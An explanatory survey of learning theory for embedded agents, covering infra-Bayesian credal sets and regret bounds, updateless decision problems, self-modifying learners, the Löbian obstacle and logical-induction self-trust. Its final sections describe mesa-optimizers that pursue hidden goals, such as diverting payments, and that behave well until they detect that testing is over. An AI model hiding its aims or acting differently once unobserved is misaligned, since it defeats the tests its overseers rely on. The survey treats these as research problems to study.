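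In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains to Filan that false claims about the odd bits can also lead the learner to false beliefs about the even ones. Suppose that 60% of the even bits and 80% of the odd bits are 1s. One hypothesis gives the correct 60% for even bits but 50% for odd bits, and another gives 50% for even bits but the correct 80% for odd bits. After 100 bits of each kind in these proportions, a Bayesian who started with equal weights favors the second hypothesis by about 31 million to 1. The Bayesian is then practically certain that 50% of the even bits are 1s, although the first hypothesis gave the correct figure.

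The learner could avoid this mistake by using the same description of the odd bits in both hypotheses, since the odd bits would then favor neither. But it would have to know in advance which parts of the world it can treat separately, and it would still make bad bets on the odd bits. If it thought they were fair coin tosses, it would pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next odd bit is 0, even though the ticket pays only 20 cents on average.

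In infra-Bayesianism, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the set of all probability distributions that make this certain. The odd bits are coin tosses in some of these distributions, all 1s in others, and the answers to the halting problem in one. The hypothesis is easy to state even though it includes distributions that no learner could model.

This set is a credal set, meaning that it is closed and convex. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains the limits of sequences of its members. Adding these averages and limits doesn't change the worst expected reward of any action, so the requirements don't affect the learner's decisions, which depend only on that reward. But replacing the whole set with one average distribution would again commit the learner to definite probabilities for the odd bits.

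An infra-Bayesian learner can have many such hypotheses and a prior over them, like an ordinary Bayesian. It can learn and use the regularity in the even bits if one of its credal sets contains the true distribution, however complicated the odd bits are.

### Choosing by the worst case

The agent chooses the action whose worst expected reward over the credal set is highest. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads with probability between 0.30 and 0.45. A bet that pays 1 on tails has an expected value between 0.55 and 0.70, so the agent values it at 0.55 and prefers it to a sure 0.5. It values the same bet on heads at 0.30.

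*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People usually don't care which color they bet on, but they value a $100 bet on either color less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this for someone who maximizes expected money, because the values of the two bets on an urn would have to add up to $100. If someone's credal set puts the chance of red in the second urn between 40% and 60%, each bet on that urn is worth $40 to them, and each bet on the first urn is worth $50.

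Randomizing can raise the guaranteed value. If that person tosses a fair coin to choose a color, the bet on the second urn is worth $50 whatever the urn contains. A Bayesian can never do better by randomizing than by taking the best single action.

The agent chooses as if it were playing against an opponent who picks the worst distribution in the set. Kosoy emphasizes that this opponent is only a mathematical way to represent caution about uncertainty that the agent can't quantify.

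### Regret with an unpredictable environment

The simplest learning problem of this kind is a *bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm, and sees only the outcome of that arm. In Kosoy's version, a hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. Each round, the learner picks an arm x, and an adversary, who may take the entire history into account, picks any distribution in the true hypothesis's credal set for x. An outcome y is drawn from that distribution, and the learner receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a known function.

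The benchmark is the highest reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis h* could guarantee in one round:

V* = max over arms x of the minimum, over distributions P in h*(x), of the expected reward.

Regret over T rounds is T·V* minus the learner's expected total reward.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a learner sets a city's traffic lights every day. Residents drive to either the beach or the cinema on separate roads, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of daily trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the beach and the cinema may change unpredictably, even in response to the lights.

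For instance, suppose residents make 1,000 trips a day, another 1,000 drivers use the crossing road, and the lights repeat every 90 seconds. The best guarantee comes from giving residents 30 seconds of green at both intersections. Residents then wait 20 seconds on average on either road, and drivers on the crossing road wait 5 seconds at each intersection. The total wait is 30,000 seconds a day, however many residents take each road. Giving the cinema road 45 seconds of green instead would reduce the total to 27,500 if everyone went to the cinema, but raise it to 36,250 if everyone went to the beach. A learner that settles on the 30-second setting has no further regret, even if everyone goes to the cinema every day.

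This benchmark is lower than the usual one, which compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that for some environments with credal sets, regret under the usual benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length, which the lower benchmark avoids.

### What the bounds require

Kosoy proves that an algorithm can keep regret from growing faster than √N over N rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms. The algorithm keeps the hypotheses that still fit its observations and selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward. This choice is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but pessimistic about the environment, because the guaranteed reward is the worst case under that hypothesis. The algorithm then plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome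 rules out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses.

The theorem requires each credal set to consist of all distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations, which must depend linearly on the unknown parameters. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too quickly. The bound also grows with the number of parameters and equations, and gets worse if the equations only just touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes. If every false hypothesis that could mislead the learner differs from the truth by a fixed margin on the arm it recommends, regret grows only like ln N.

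Requiring equations rules out many natural partial hypotheses, such as "the expected reward is at least 0.7". Kosoy shows that allowing inequalities can make learning very slow. In one family of examples with arms described by 21 numbers, regret must grow at least like N^0.9. At that rate, halving the regret per round takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when regret grows like √N.

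Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider range of decision problems. Their algorithm uses an estimator that works like a prediction market, an idea inspired partly by logical induction. Each hypothesis acts as a bettor that profits if it is true and the market's predictions keep falling outside its credal set. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, which limits how much any of them can win. The prediction error in each round is a squared distance of at most 1. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

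Predictions that are accurate in this sense can still overestimate the reward. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm earns at least 0.7 on average, and the arm always earns 0.8. An estimator that keeps predicting 0.9 agrees with the hypothesis but is too high in every round. The market therefore includes a "pessimistic" bettor that profits when predicted rewards are too high. This limits the total overestimate in 10,000 rounds to about 470, again with probability 99%.

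Appel and Kosoy also show when such problems are learnable, meaning that an algorithm can keep regret growing no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. They measure how much regret an agent may have to accept while its observations distinguish the relevant hypotheses by no more than ε. If this regret shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimator's errors grow slowly enough, the problem is learnable. If the regret shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the problem in this sense.

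Their results cover episodic reinforcement learning in which the environment picks every reward and next state from a credal set. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, regret over T episodes grows like H·√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this is about 0.45 per episode after a million episodes and 0.045 after 100 million, on a scale where an episode's guaranteed reward is at most 1. Because every episode starts over, the results don't cover traps.

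The length of an episode also determines what the agent can learn about opponents that react to it. If each move in the earlier prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat is a separate episode, a true hypothesis must allow both responses to either move, because tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. The best payoff the agent can guarantee is then 1 per move, by defecting. But if an episode is a whole game of 100 moves and the opponent starts afresh each game, the agent can compare policies for the whole game. The hypothesis that the opponent plays tit-for-tat then guarantees about 2 per move.

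Partial hypotheses also make sense for pure prediction. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) lets the learner predict several labels at once. The prediction is correct if one of them is the actual label and the true hypothesis allows all of them. For example, suppose a viewer may want either a comedy or a documentary on some evenings, but never a horror film. Recommending both a comedy and a documentary on those evenings would be correct, but adding a horror film would make the recommendation wrong. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes in N rounds is always either bounded by a constant, proportional to √N, or equal to N.

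### The cost of computing the worst case

These regret bounds don't guarantee that the algorithms run in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for a class of these problems. The arms and the outcomes must each form a ball, and linear equations again define the hypotheses.

Their simplest algorithm divides time into blocks and plays one arm throughout each block. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the average outcomes that seem possible for each arm, and chooses the arm with the best worst case among them. If the average outcome of a block falls outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log T enlargements. The learner may never discover every outcome the true hypothesis allows, but it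 doesn't need to know about outcomes that the adversary never produces.

With blocks of fixed length, regret grows like T^(2/3). A better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are clearly outside the ellipsoid, which reduces the rate to √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are about 1% and 0.1% of the rounds. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that worked from their notes.

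Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is then hard. This is a serious limitation, because a finite list is often the most natural way to describe what might happen. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. An embedded agent would therefore need hypotheses with more structure than partial models have in general.

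### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that judges its options by their worst case can make a plan and then want to abandon it when it learns something it had expected. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If the ball is yellow, the agent receives $1. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow and bets on red or black, winning $1 if it is right.

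Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on black. The agent then wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability exactly 2/3, so the plan is worth 67 cents. Betting on red wins if the ball is red or yellow. In the worst case there are no yellow balls, so that plan is worth only 33 cents.

Now suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution in its credal set by Bayes' rule. The probability of black then ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red from 1/3 to 1. The agent now values a bet on black at nothing and a bet on red at 33 cents, so it switches to red. Following this rule lowers its guaranteed expected payoff from 67 cents to 33.

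The agent can avoid the problem by choosing its whole policy in advance and never reconsidering it. To allow updating, Kosoy and Appel record with each distribution how probable it made the observation and how much the possibilities that the observation ruled out would have contributed to the agent's expected earnings. If there are k black balls, a bet on black contributes k/90, and the yellow balls would have contributed (60 − k)/90. The sum is 2/3 for every k, so the agent still prefers black. Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in a different mathematical form. She and Appel developed the version with sets and connected it to reinforcement learning.

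### Newcomb's problem as a hypothesis

This way of updating takes into account what would have happened after other observations, as an agent must in counterfactual mugging. But a hypothesis must still express how the environment depends on what the agent would do.

One solution is the Nirvana trick, which adds an imaginary outcome with infinite reward. In Newcomb's problem, the credal set contains two environments. In one, the opaque box holds $1,000,000, and taking both boxes leads to Nirvana. In the other, the opaque box is empty, and taking only that box leads to Nirvana. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it ignores any environment in which its choice would prove the predictor wrong. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

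The same device works for counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands on heads and the agent does the opposite of what the predictor expected, it goes to Nirvana. The policy of paying is then worth $499,950 in the worst case, while refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands on heads, the update rule keeps the $500,000 that tails contributes to the expected value of paying, so the agent still pays.

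An agent can learn such a hypothesis if it faces the problem repeatedly. Suppose one of its hypotheses is that the predictor is right at least 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Under this hypothesis, one-boxing is guaranteed to earn at least $900,000 a round on average, and two-boxing at least $1,000. If the hypothesis is true, an agent with low regret must average close to $900,000 or more, so it must one-box in most rounds. The agent might first try the hypothesis that the opaque box is always full, under which two-boxing earns $1,001,000, but it would soon find the box empty and reject that hypothesis.

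Defenders of causal decision theory could object that the Nirvana trick assumes the answer, because it deliberately makes the possibility that an agent two-boxes and finds the box full irrelevant. Infra-Bayesianism gives a precise way to compute the answer updateless decision theory recommends, but it doesn't prove that this answer is rational.

### How much do partial models help?

Planning for the worst can make an agent too cautious. If its only hypothesis puts no constraint on the odd bits, it will pay nothing for a bet on them, even after seeing that 800 of 1,000 odd bits were 1s. A robot whose hypothesis included the possibility that people would block every path it took would have no reason to leave its charger.

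The learner is less pessimistic if its class also contains more specific hypotheses. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If every even bit is 0 and the odd bits are 1s 80% of the time, then "every even bit is 0" is true, and so is a hypothesis that states both facts. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis must earn about as much as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. In the traffic example, a learner that also considered "everyone goes to the cinema" would eventually have to take advantage of this if it were true. The learner therefore stays pessimistic only about patterns that no hypothesis in its class describes, but a large world may contain many of these.

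The benchmark may also be too low to be useful. If every true hypothesis allows a disaster in every round, whatever the agent does, then V* is the value of a disaster and every policy has low regret. The learner needs at least one true hypothesis that limits what can go wrong, such as "the chance of a disaster is at most 1% if I stay on this road".

Infra-Bayesianism also weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. At least one partial hypothesis must still be true, and simple claims about the world usually have exceptions. If a faulty sensor turns a single even bit into a 1, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is false and no longer gives the agent any guarantee. The agent could use a looser hypothesis, such as "each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.99". But this replaces an equation with an inequality, and inequalities can make learning extremely slow when there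 are many dimensions.

This isn't always a problem. Standard methods for adversarial bandits still work when there are few arms, and Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning result allows inequalities when there are finitely many states and actions. In a large world, though, the agent needs partial hypotheses that are loose enough to be true, specific enough to be useful and simple enough to learn. The theorems don't establish that such hypotheses exist for the environments an embedded agent will face.

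### Finding oneself in the universe

All of these learners still have a Cartesian boundary, and their hypotheses describe only how outcomes depend on actions. Such hypotheses give the agent's own inputs and outputs a special role, called *Cartesian privilege*. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, also by Kosoy and Appel, is an attempt to remove this privilege.

Kosoy illustrates the problem with an AI that sees through a camera. A law of physics describes particles and fields, but the AI has to predict pixels, so it must add "bridge rules" that translate from one to the other. These rules may be much more complicated than the law, so a preference for simple hypotheses no longer works as it does in science. If someone throws a towel over the camera, for example, the AI may seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, since this adds very little complexity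 to a description of its inputs. A physicist would find the idea absurd, because that camera has no special role in physics. Such an AI also can't make sense of evolution or cosmology as an explanation of its own origin, since its hypotheses cover only its own experience.

A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, including the physical world, the results of computations, and how the two are related. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in this universe where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. If the code isn't running anywhere, the agent can more or less ignore that universe.

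To make this work, the theory needs to define what it means for a physical object to run a program. Roughly, the object's state must depend on the program's output. A calculator that shows 12 after someone enters 3 × 4 would show something else if the multiplication had a different result, whereas a poster that reads 12 would look the same. Since the result of a multiplication can't really be different, this definition relies on the agent's uncertainty about computations. Kosoy says the theory grew out of her work on agents that can run programs of their choice and learn from the outputs.

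Under this approach, the agent's goals can depend on which programs run and what they output, but the agent can't consider it worse for an additional program to run, other things being equal. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It seems to conflict with ordinary human values, since many people would want to prevent a detailed simulation of someone in agony.

The regret bounds in this section are all for a learner that picks an arm and then receives an outcome, so they don't apply to physicalist agents. A similar guarantee for a physicalist agent would have to cover universes in which its program starts late, runs in several places or stops halfway. It would also have to cover universes in which the agent or something else changes the program.

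## Learners that modify themselves

The learners described so far update their beliefs from data but keep the same learning algorithm. Emmy can also change her algorithm. She then needs to know whether the new version can still learn, and whether she has good reason to trust it to act in her place. Learning theory partly answers the first question, while research on trust has relied mostly on mathematical logic.

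### What a learner can change

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide self-modification into five "axes". A learner can change its training algorithm, its hypothesis class, its architecture (how information flows through it), its substrate (the machine and memory it runs on), or the rule by which it selects and approves changes. In their model, a learner makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility on the evidence it has. Utility may depend on how well the learner fits the data, how fast it runs, or anything else it can calculate.

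In one example, the inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and the learner labels each input by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most d. The learner can switch to another method of fitting the polynomial, which changes how it searches this class of rules, or raise d by one, which adds new rules to the class.

The class has VC dimension d + 1. Some polynomial of degree at most d passes through any d + 1 values at different inputs, so the class can label d + 1 points in every possible way. It can't give d + 2 points alternating labels, because that would take d + 1 zero crossings and the polynomial has at most d roots. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.05 of the best rule's error rate with 99% confidence takes about 3,400 examples at degree 3 and 42,000 at degree 99.

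A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any 20 examples with different inputs, even if coin tosses determined the labels. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit may therefore memorize noise.

### When learnability survives

Wang and colleagues consider the *policy-reachable family*, the union of all hypothesis classes that the learner could reach by following its self-modification policy. They prove that self-modification preserves PAC learnability if and only if this family has finite VC dimension.

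If the dimension is finite, the usual agnostic argument applies to the whole family at once, because a large enough sample makes every rule's training error close to its true error. The rule with the lowest training error in the learner's final class therefore has true error within ε of the best in that class. This holds whichever class the learner moves to, even if it used the same sample to choose.

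If the family of reachable rules has infinite VC dimension, it shatters sets of every size, and the lower bound for such classes applies. No sample size is large enough for the whole family, because whatever the size, the learner cannot learn some reachable rule from that many examples.

Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately does not ensure that a self-modifying learner can generalize. A class with a single rule has VC dimension 0, since it can't give a point both labels. But the class of all rules that answer 1 on some finite set of inputs and 0 everywhere else has infinite VC dimension, because these rules can label any finite set of points in every way. The papaya buyer who memorized her sample used a rule of this kind. If a learner looks at the sample and then adopts a class containing only the memorizing rule, its class has VC dimension 0 at every moment, yet it learns nothing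 about new papayas. An earlier version of the paper stated the theorem with a limit on each reachable class, and its proof had to assume that all of these classes lay inside one family of bounded VC dimension. The current version limits the VC dimension of the union of the reachable classes.

The theorem only rules out a single sample size that works for every reachable rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook also describes a weaker guarantee, in which the number of examples may depend on the rule the learner is compared with. Polynomials of unlimited degree can be learned in this weaker sense if the learner penalizes higher degrees.

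Large neural networks also often predict well with far more capacity than PAC bounds seem to allow. In the earlier version, Wang and colleagues reply that a single such model may do well but that risk accumulates over hundreds of expansions. They cite an experiment in which the test loss was 0.409 without a limit on capacity and 0.350 with one. This is some evidence that limits help, but it doesn't show that learning generally fails without them.

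They also prove that some learners will keep expanding their class forever. The theorem assumes that the learner can always enlarge its class without worsening the fit, and that its utility rewards capacity for its own sake. The result depends largely on the second assumption, and a designer could leave such a reward out.

### Changing the algorithm or the machine

Changing only the training algorithm does not change the hypothesis class. If the class has infinite VC dimension, no algorithm can make it PAC learnable. If the dimension is finite, any algorithm that minimizes training error keeps the usual PAC guarantee.

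For learners that adjust their parameters in small steps and may not reach the minimum, Wang and colleagues limit the expected gap between true and training error in terms of M, the sum of all step sizes. With m examples, the gap is at most

(2LG/m) · M · e^(βM),

where L, G and β describe how quickly the loss and its slope can change. If all three equal 1 and m is 10,000, the bound is about 0.003 for M = 2. For M = 10 it is 44, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. The proof also requires that replacing one example never changes the step sizes, so it excludes learners that choose their step sizes by looking closely at the training data.

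Changing the machine a learner runs on can make a class of rules unlearnable even if its VC dimension is finite. Threshold rules on the whole numbers, for example, have VC dimension 1. A learner with only 10 bits of memory must end its training in one of 1,024 states, so it can produce at most 1,024 rules. Since there are infinitely many whole numbers, some pair of them must get matching labels from every one of these rules. If the true cutoff lies between those two numbers, and the data contain only them, equally often, the learner is wrong half the time however many examples it sees.

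Every physical computer has finite memory, so this result applies to all of them, but in practice it matters only when the problem is too large for the memory. Ten bits, for example, are enough for cutoffs between 1 and 1,000.

### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for approving changes that keeps the learner within a family of bounded dimension. It has two conditions:

- **Capacity:** the new hypothesis class must lie inside a fixed family of VC dimension at most K.
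- **Validation:** the new rule's error on a separate validation sample must be lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ.

Here ε is a margin large enough that, with high probability, every rule in the fixed family has a validation error within ε of its true error, and τ is the minimum improvement the learner requires.

Suppose the learner may use polynomials of degree at most 9, so K = 10, and let ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01. If the current rule has a validation error of 30%, the learner accepts only a change that brings it down to 25% or less. The old rule's true error is at least 28% and the new rule's is at most 27%, so the true error has fallen by at least τ. The validation error starts at 30% and falls by at least five points with each change, so the learner can accept at most six changes.

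The validation gate depends on the capacity gate because a learner that tried enough changes could find a rule that did well on the validation sample by luck. With limited capacity, the margin ε covers all permitted rules at once, so the learner can reuse the same sample for every change. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.02 with 99% confidence requires about 36,500 validation examples.

The rule is cautious enough to reject a real improvement of three percentage points in this example. It can also leave the learner stuck, and the final guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares the learner only with the best member of the class the learner ends up with. If the right polynomial has degree 5, but going from degree 3 to degree 4 helps too little, a learner that adds one degree at a time stays at 3.

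The limit K can grow with the amount of data. If K is the square root of the number of training examples m, the dimension can reach 100 with 10,000 examples and 1,000 with a million. The bound on the excess error, which is of order √(K/m), still falls from about 0.1 to 0.03. This gives a separate guarantee for each sample size instead of a PAC guarantee for one fixed class.

All this assumes that the gates stay in place. If the learner can change its rule for approving changes, Wang and colleagues require every such change to preserve the same limit. Something must then check that the new rule will lead to sound decisions about changes nobody has proposed yet. The proofs in their model don't help, because they cover only the immediate gain in utility on the current evidence, which the learner can calculate.

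### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a robot takes an action only if it can prove, in some proof system T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to hand over control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The robot knows that if the successor takes action A, then T proves that A is safe. To conclude that A is safe, it also needs the statement "if T proves that A is safe, then A is safe".

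By Löb's theorem, which also leads to the agent's error in the five-and-ten problem, T proves this statement only if it already proves that A is safe. The robot can therefore approve only actions that it could have proved safe itself. It can't give general approval to a successor whose actions it hasn't checked, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does. This limit is called the *Löbian obstacle*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can't prove that it is reliable about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

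*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If mathematicians could prove within their own system the seemingly harmless claim that the conjecture is true if it is provable, Löb's theorem would give them a proof of the conjecture itself, even if it were false. Critch also proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, so restricting an agent to short proofs doesn't by itself remove the problem.

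Partial trust is possible. ZFC, the standard axiom system for mathematics, has infinitely many axioms. Given any finite set of these axioms, ZFC can prove that set consistent, but it can't prove that all of them together are consistent unless it is itself inconsistent. A robot that reasons in ZFC can prove the consistency of a successor that uses finitely many of its axioms, but not of one that uses them all.

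The obstacle extends beyond agents that search for mathematical proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that it affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory and computer science. These logics assume that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows them, and knows every theorem of the logic. If the agent can also consider sentences that refer to its own knowledge, Löb's theorem follows. Usually "whatever the agent knows is true" is also a theorem, so the agent knows it. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every statement, including false ones, which is a contradiction. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

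### Tiling agents and Vingean reflection

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave the problem its name in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it approves successors that resemble it in the important respects, and those successors do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the *tiling agents* entry on LessWrong, an online forum, trust between such agents means a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true.

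A stronger proof system can supply this proof. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. But after ten replacements only the original T is left. An agent that wants to improve itself would have to accept a weaker proof system every time.

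Some chains of agents avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) gives two ways to build an endless chain in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's proof system falls below a chosen strength. Löb's theorem still applies to each agent, so none can endorse everything its own system proves. The paper also describes an easier version of the problem, in which the successor only proves theorems and the first agent takes all the actions. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting part of its code off limits.

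Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, explain why an agent needs general trust. If it could predict exactly what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. It must therefore reason about the successor abstractly, for instance from the fact that the successor acts only on sound arguments. They call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They doubt that real agents will rely entirely on formal proofs, but consider proofs the best available model of this kind of reasoning.

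They also discuss a case in which an agent trusts its successors too easily. Each day's agent wants a button to be pressed eventually, and can either press it or leave the job to the next day's agent. If every agent can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, they all leave the job to their successors and nobody ever presses it. The obstacle is therefore more than a technical nuisance, because an agent that could prove its successors trustworthy this easily would be proving something false. A deadline would solve this particular problem, since the last agent before it would have nobody to leave the job to.

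### Trust in later probabilities

Logical induction weakens the obstacle by replacing proof with probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a *self-trust* theorem for logical inductors. Roughly, conditional on giving a statement a probability above 80% on some future day, a logical inductor now gives that statement a probability of at least about 80%.

A trader enforces this by profiting from prices that violate it. Suppose the inductor gives a 50% chance to the event that a statement's price will be above 80 cents on day 1,000. It should then give at least a 40% chance to the combined claim that this event happens and the statement is true. If a share in the combined claim costs only 35 cents, a trader can buy one and sell 0.8 of a share in the event for 40 cents, which leaves 5 cents. If the event doesn't happen, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 5 cents. If it does happen,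 the trader owes 80 cents but can sell the combined share for more than that, because it is now worth as much as a share in the statement. A logical inductor must eventually stop making such errors. The actual theorem uses a slightly gradual threshold instead of a sharp one at 80 cents, because traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices.

The inductor can also come to trust its axioms for practical purposes. If the axioms are consistent, a program that searches them for a contradiction never stops, though the axioms can't prove this. The inductor still becomes almost certain, by the earlier result on halting, that the program won't find a contradiction in any reasonable time.

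The inductor's trust in its later beliefs doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because it never proves that those beliefs are correct. It only expects them to be at least as good as its present ones. The result covers only the future beliefs of the same algorithm given more time, so it doesn't apply to an agent that redesigns itself. It also holds only in the limit and gives no useful rate of convergence.

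*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers self-trust for another kind of reasoner, a "heuristic estimator", which would estimate mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator might raise its estimate of a quantity after learning that a good argument for a higher value exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, but nobody has built an estimator to test the idea on.

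### Keeping the ability to learn and keeping the goal

The two lines of research protect against different failures. Suppose Emmy's successor uses polynomials of degree at most 9 and passes both gates. Its predictions are then reliable, as long as the data are independent and keep coming from the same source. But the gates measure only errors and capacity, so the successor may use its predictions for a purpose that Emmy would oppose. Suppose instead that Emmy has a proof that the successor will pursue her goal as well as its knowledge allows. The proof doesn't establish whether the successor will need a hundred observations or a billion before its knowledge is useful.

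The assumption that data come from a fixed source is also harder to defend after the learner modifies itself. The validation sample dates from when the old version was acting. If the new version acts differently, or if other agents notice the change and respond, the new version's data may come from a different distribution. The Two-Gate rule would then have compared the two versions on data that no longer describe the new version's situation.

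Both problems would be easier if some part of the agent never changed. Wang and colleagues' simplest option is a gate that the learner can't edit. A reader of Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* asks whether research on tiling could assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the rest of the system becomes very capable. That may be reasonable for a machine whose designers control its hardware. But Emmy's fixed part would be made of the same material as the rest of her, and a fault or another agent could still alter it.

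## What a low average error leaves open about the learned system

The Two-Gate rule doesn't check a successor's aims, and Emmy likewise can't be sure of the aims of any part of herself that she finds by search. Suppose she wants a program to approve or reject payments from her account. She can't write one, so she searches a large set of programs for one that agrees with her past decisions. The search may find a simple checklist, or it may find a program that pursues its own goal, such as moving money to a particular account, and decides correctly for now because this keeps it in use.

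Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy's search the *base optimizer*. If the program it finds is also an optimizer, they call that program a *mesa-optimizer*. They expect the two optimizers' objectives to differ in general. A program that repeated Emmy's whole search would save her no work, so her search tends to select a program with an easier objective that led to good results in the cases she checked. Their real-world example is evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that researchers have observed neural networks acting as optimizers in restricted settings.

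### What tests of the outputs can show

A bound on average error limits how often the outputs are wrong on inputs from the distribution D. Suppose the payment program misbehaves on one request in a million. The probability that it passes 100,000 random tests is (1 − 10^(−6))^100,000, or about 90%. Over a million uses, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once. A failure that empties the account adds no more to the average error than any other mistake.

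More data can narrow this gap. With 4.6 million random tests, Emmy would have a 99% chance of seeing a failure, but a program that misbehaves on one request in a billion would probably still pass. She could instead measure the maximum error over all inputs, a stronger norm that allows no exceptions.

Whether a sample can establish such a bound depends on the hypothesis class. If the intended rule and the learned one are both polynomials of degree at most 9, and Emmy can compare their exact values, agreement on ten different inputs means that they agree everywhere. Programs in general have no such property. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that should print 1 forever, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest time before the first 0 grows faster with that length than any computable function, so Emmy can't calculate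 from the length how long to watch. Allowing only fast programs doesn't help, because a fast program can also print 1s for a long time before it prints a 0.

Separately, the error rate can rise if the inputs change after testing. If no request becomes more than c times as likely as before, the error rate grows at most c-fold. With c = 1,000, one error in a million becomes at most one in a thousand. But if the program misbehaves only on a kind of request that never occurred before, no such c exists, and more data from the old source won't help. Emmy would need data from the new source, or a bound on the maximum error that also covers the new requests.

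A mesa-optimizer can make this gap worse by looking for signs that testing is over and behaving well until it finds them. Emmy could rehearse the end of testing many times, so that the mesa-optimizer can't tell a rehearsal from the real event. Demski and Garrabrant expect these rehearsals to work slowly, because the mesa-optimizer needs only one error and can place it where it does the most damage. They also note that the world is not i.i.d. An embedded agent could rule out a change of distribution only if it had an exact model of everything relevant in its future and could run that model repeatedly during training.

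Two systems can also produce the same outputs in different ways. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, a generalization of adding hours on a clock. The mathematical components they use to compute the table vary with the random starting point. If two systems agree on every possible input, no amount of data or norm of error can distinguish them. The difference in how they compute may still matter if someone later retrains one of them, or if the computation itself affects the world, as it can when the system is embedded.

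In practice, tests cover only some inputs, and a model's internal workings determine how it behaves on the rest. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) therefore sees a role for interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. At a minimum, he wants it to distinguish a deceptive model from an aligned one that behaves identically in training.

### Networks that fit random labels

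Capacity-based bounds fail to explain why large neural networks predict well, even on new inputs from the same source. The best-known evidence comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten categories. It classified every training image correctly, and 86% of new ones. They then trained the same kind of network in the same way, but with random labels on the training images. It again fitted every training image, but classified only 9.8% of new ones correctly, no better than guessing.

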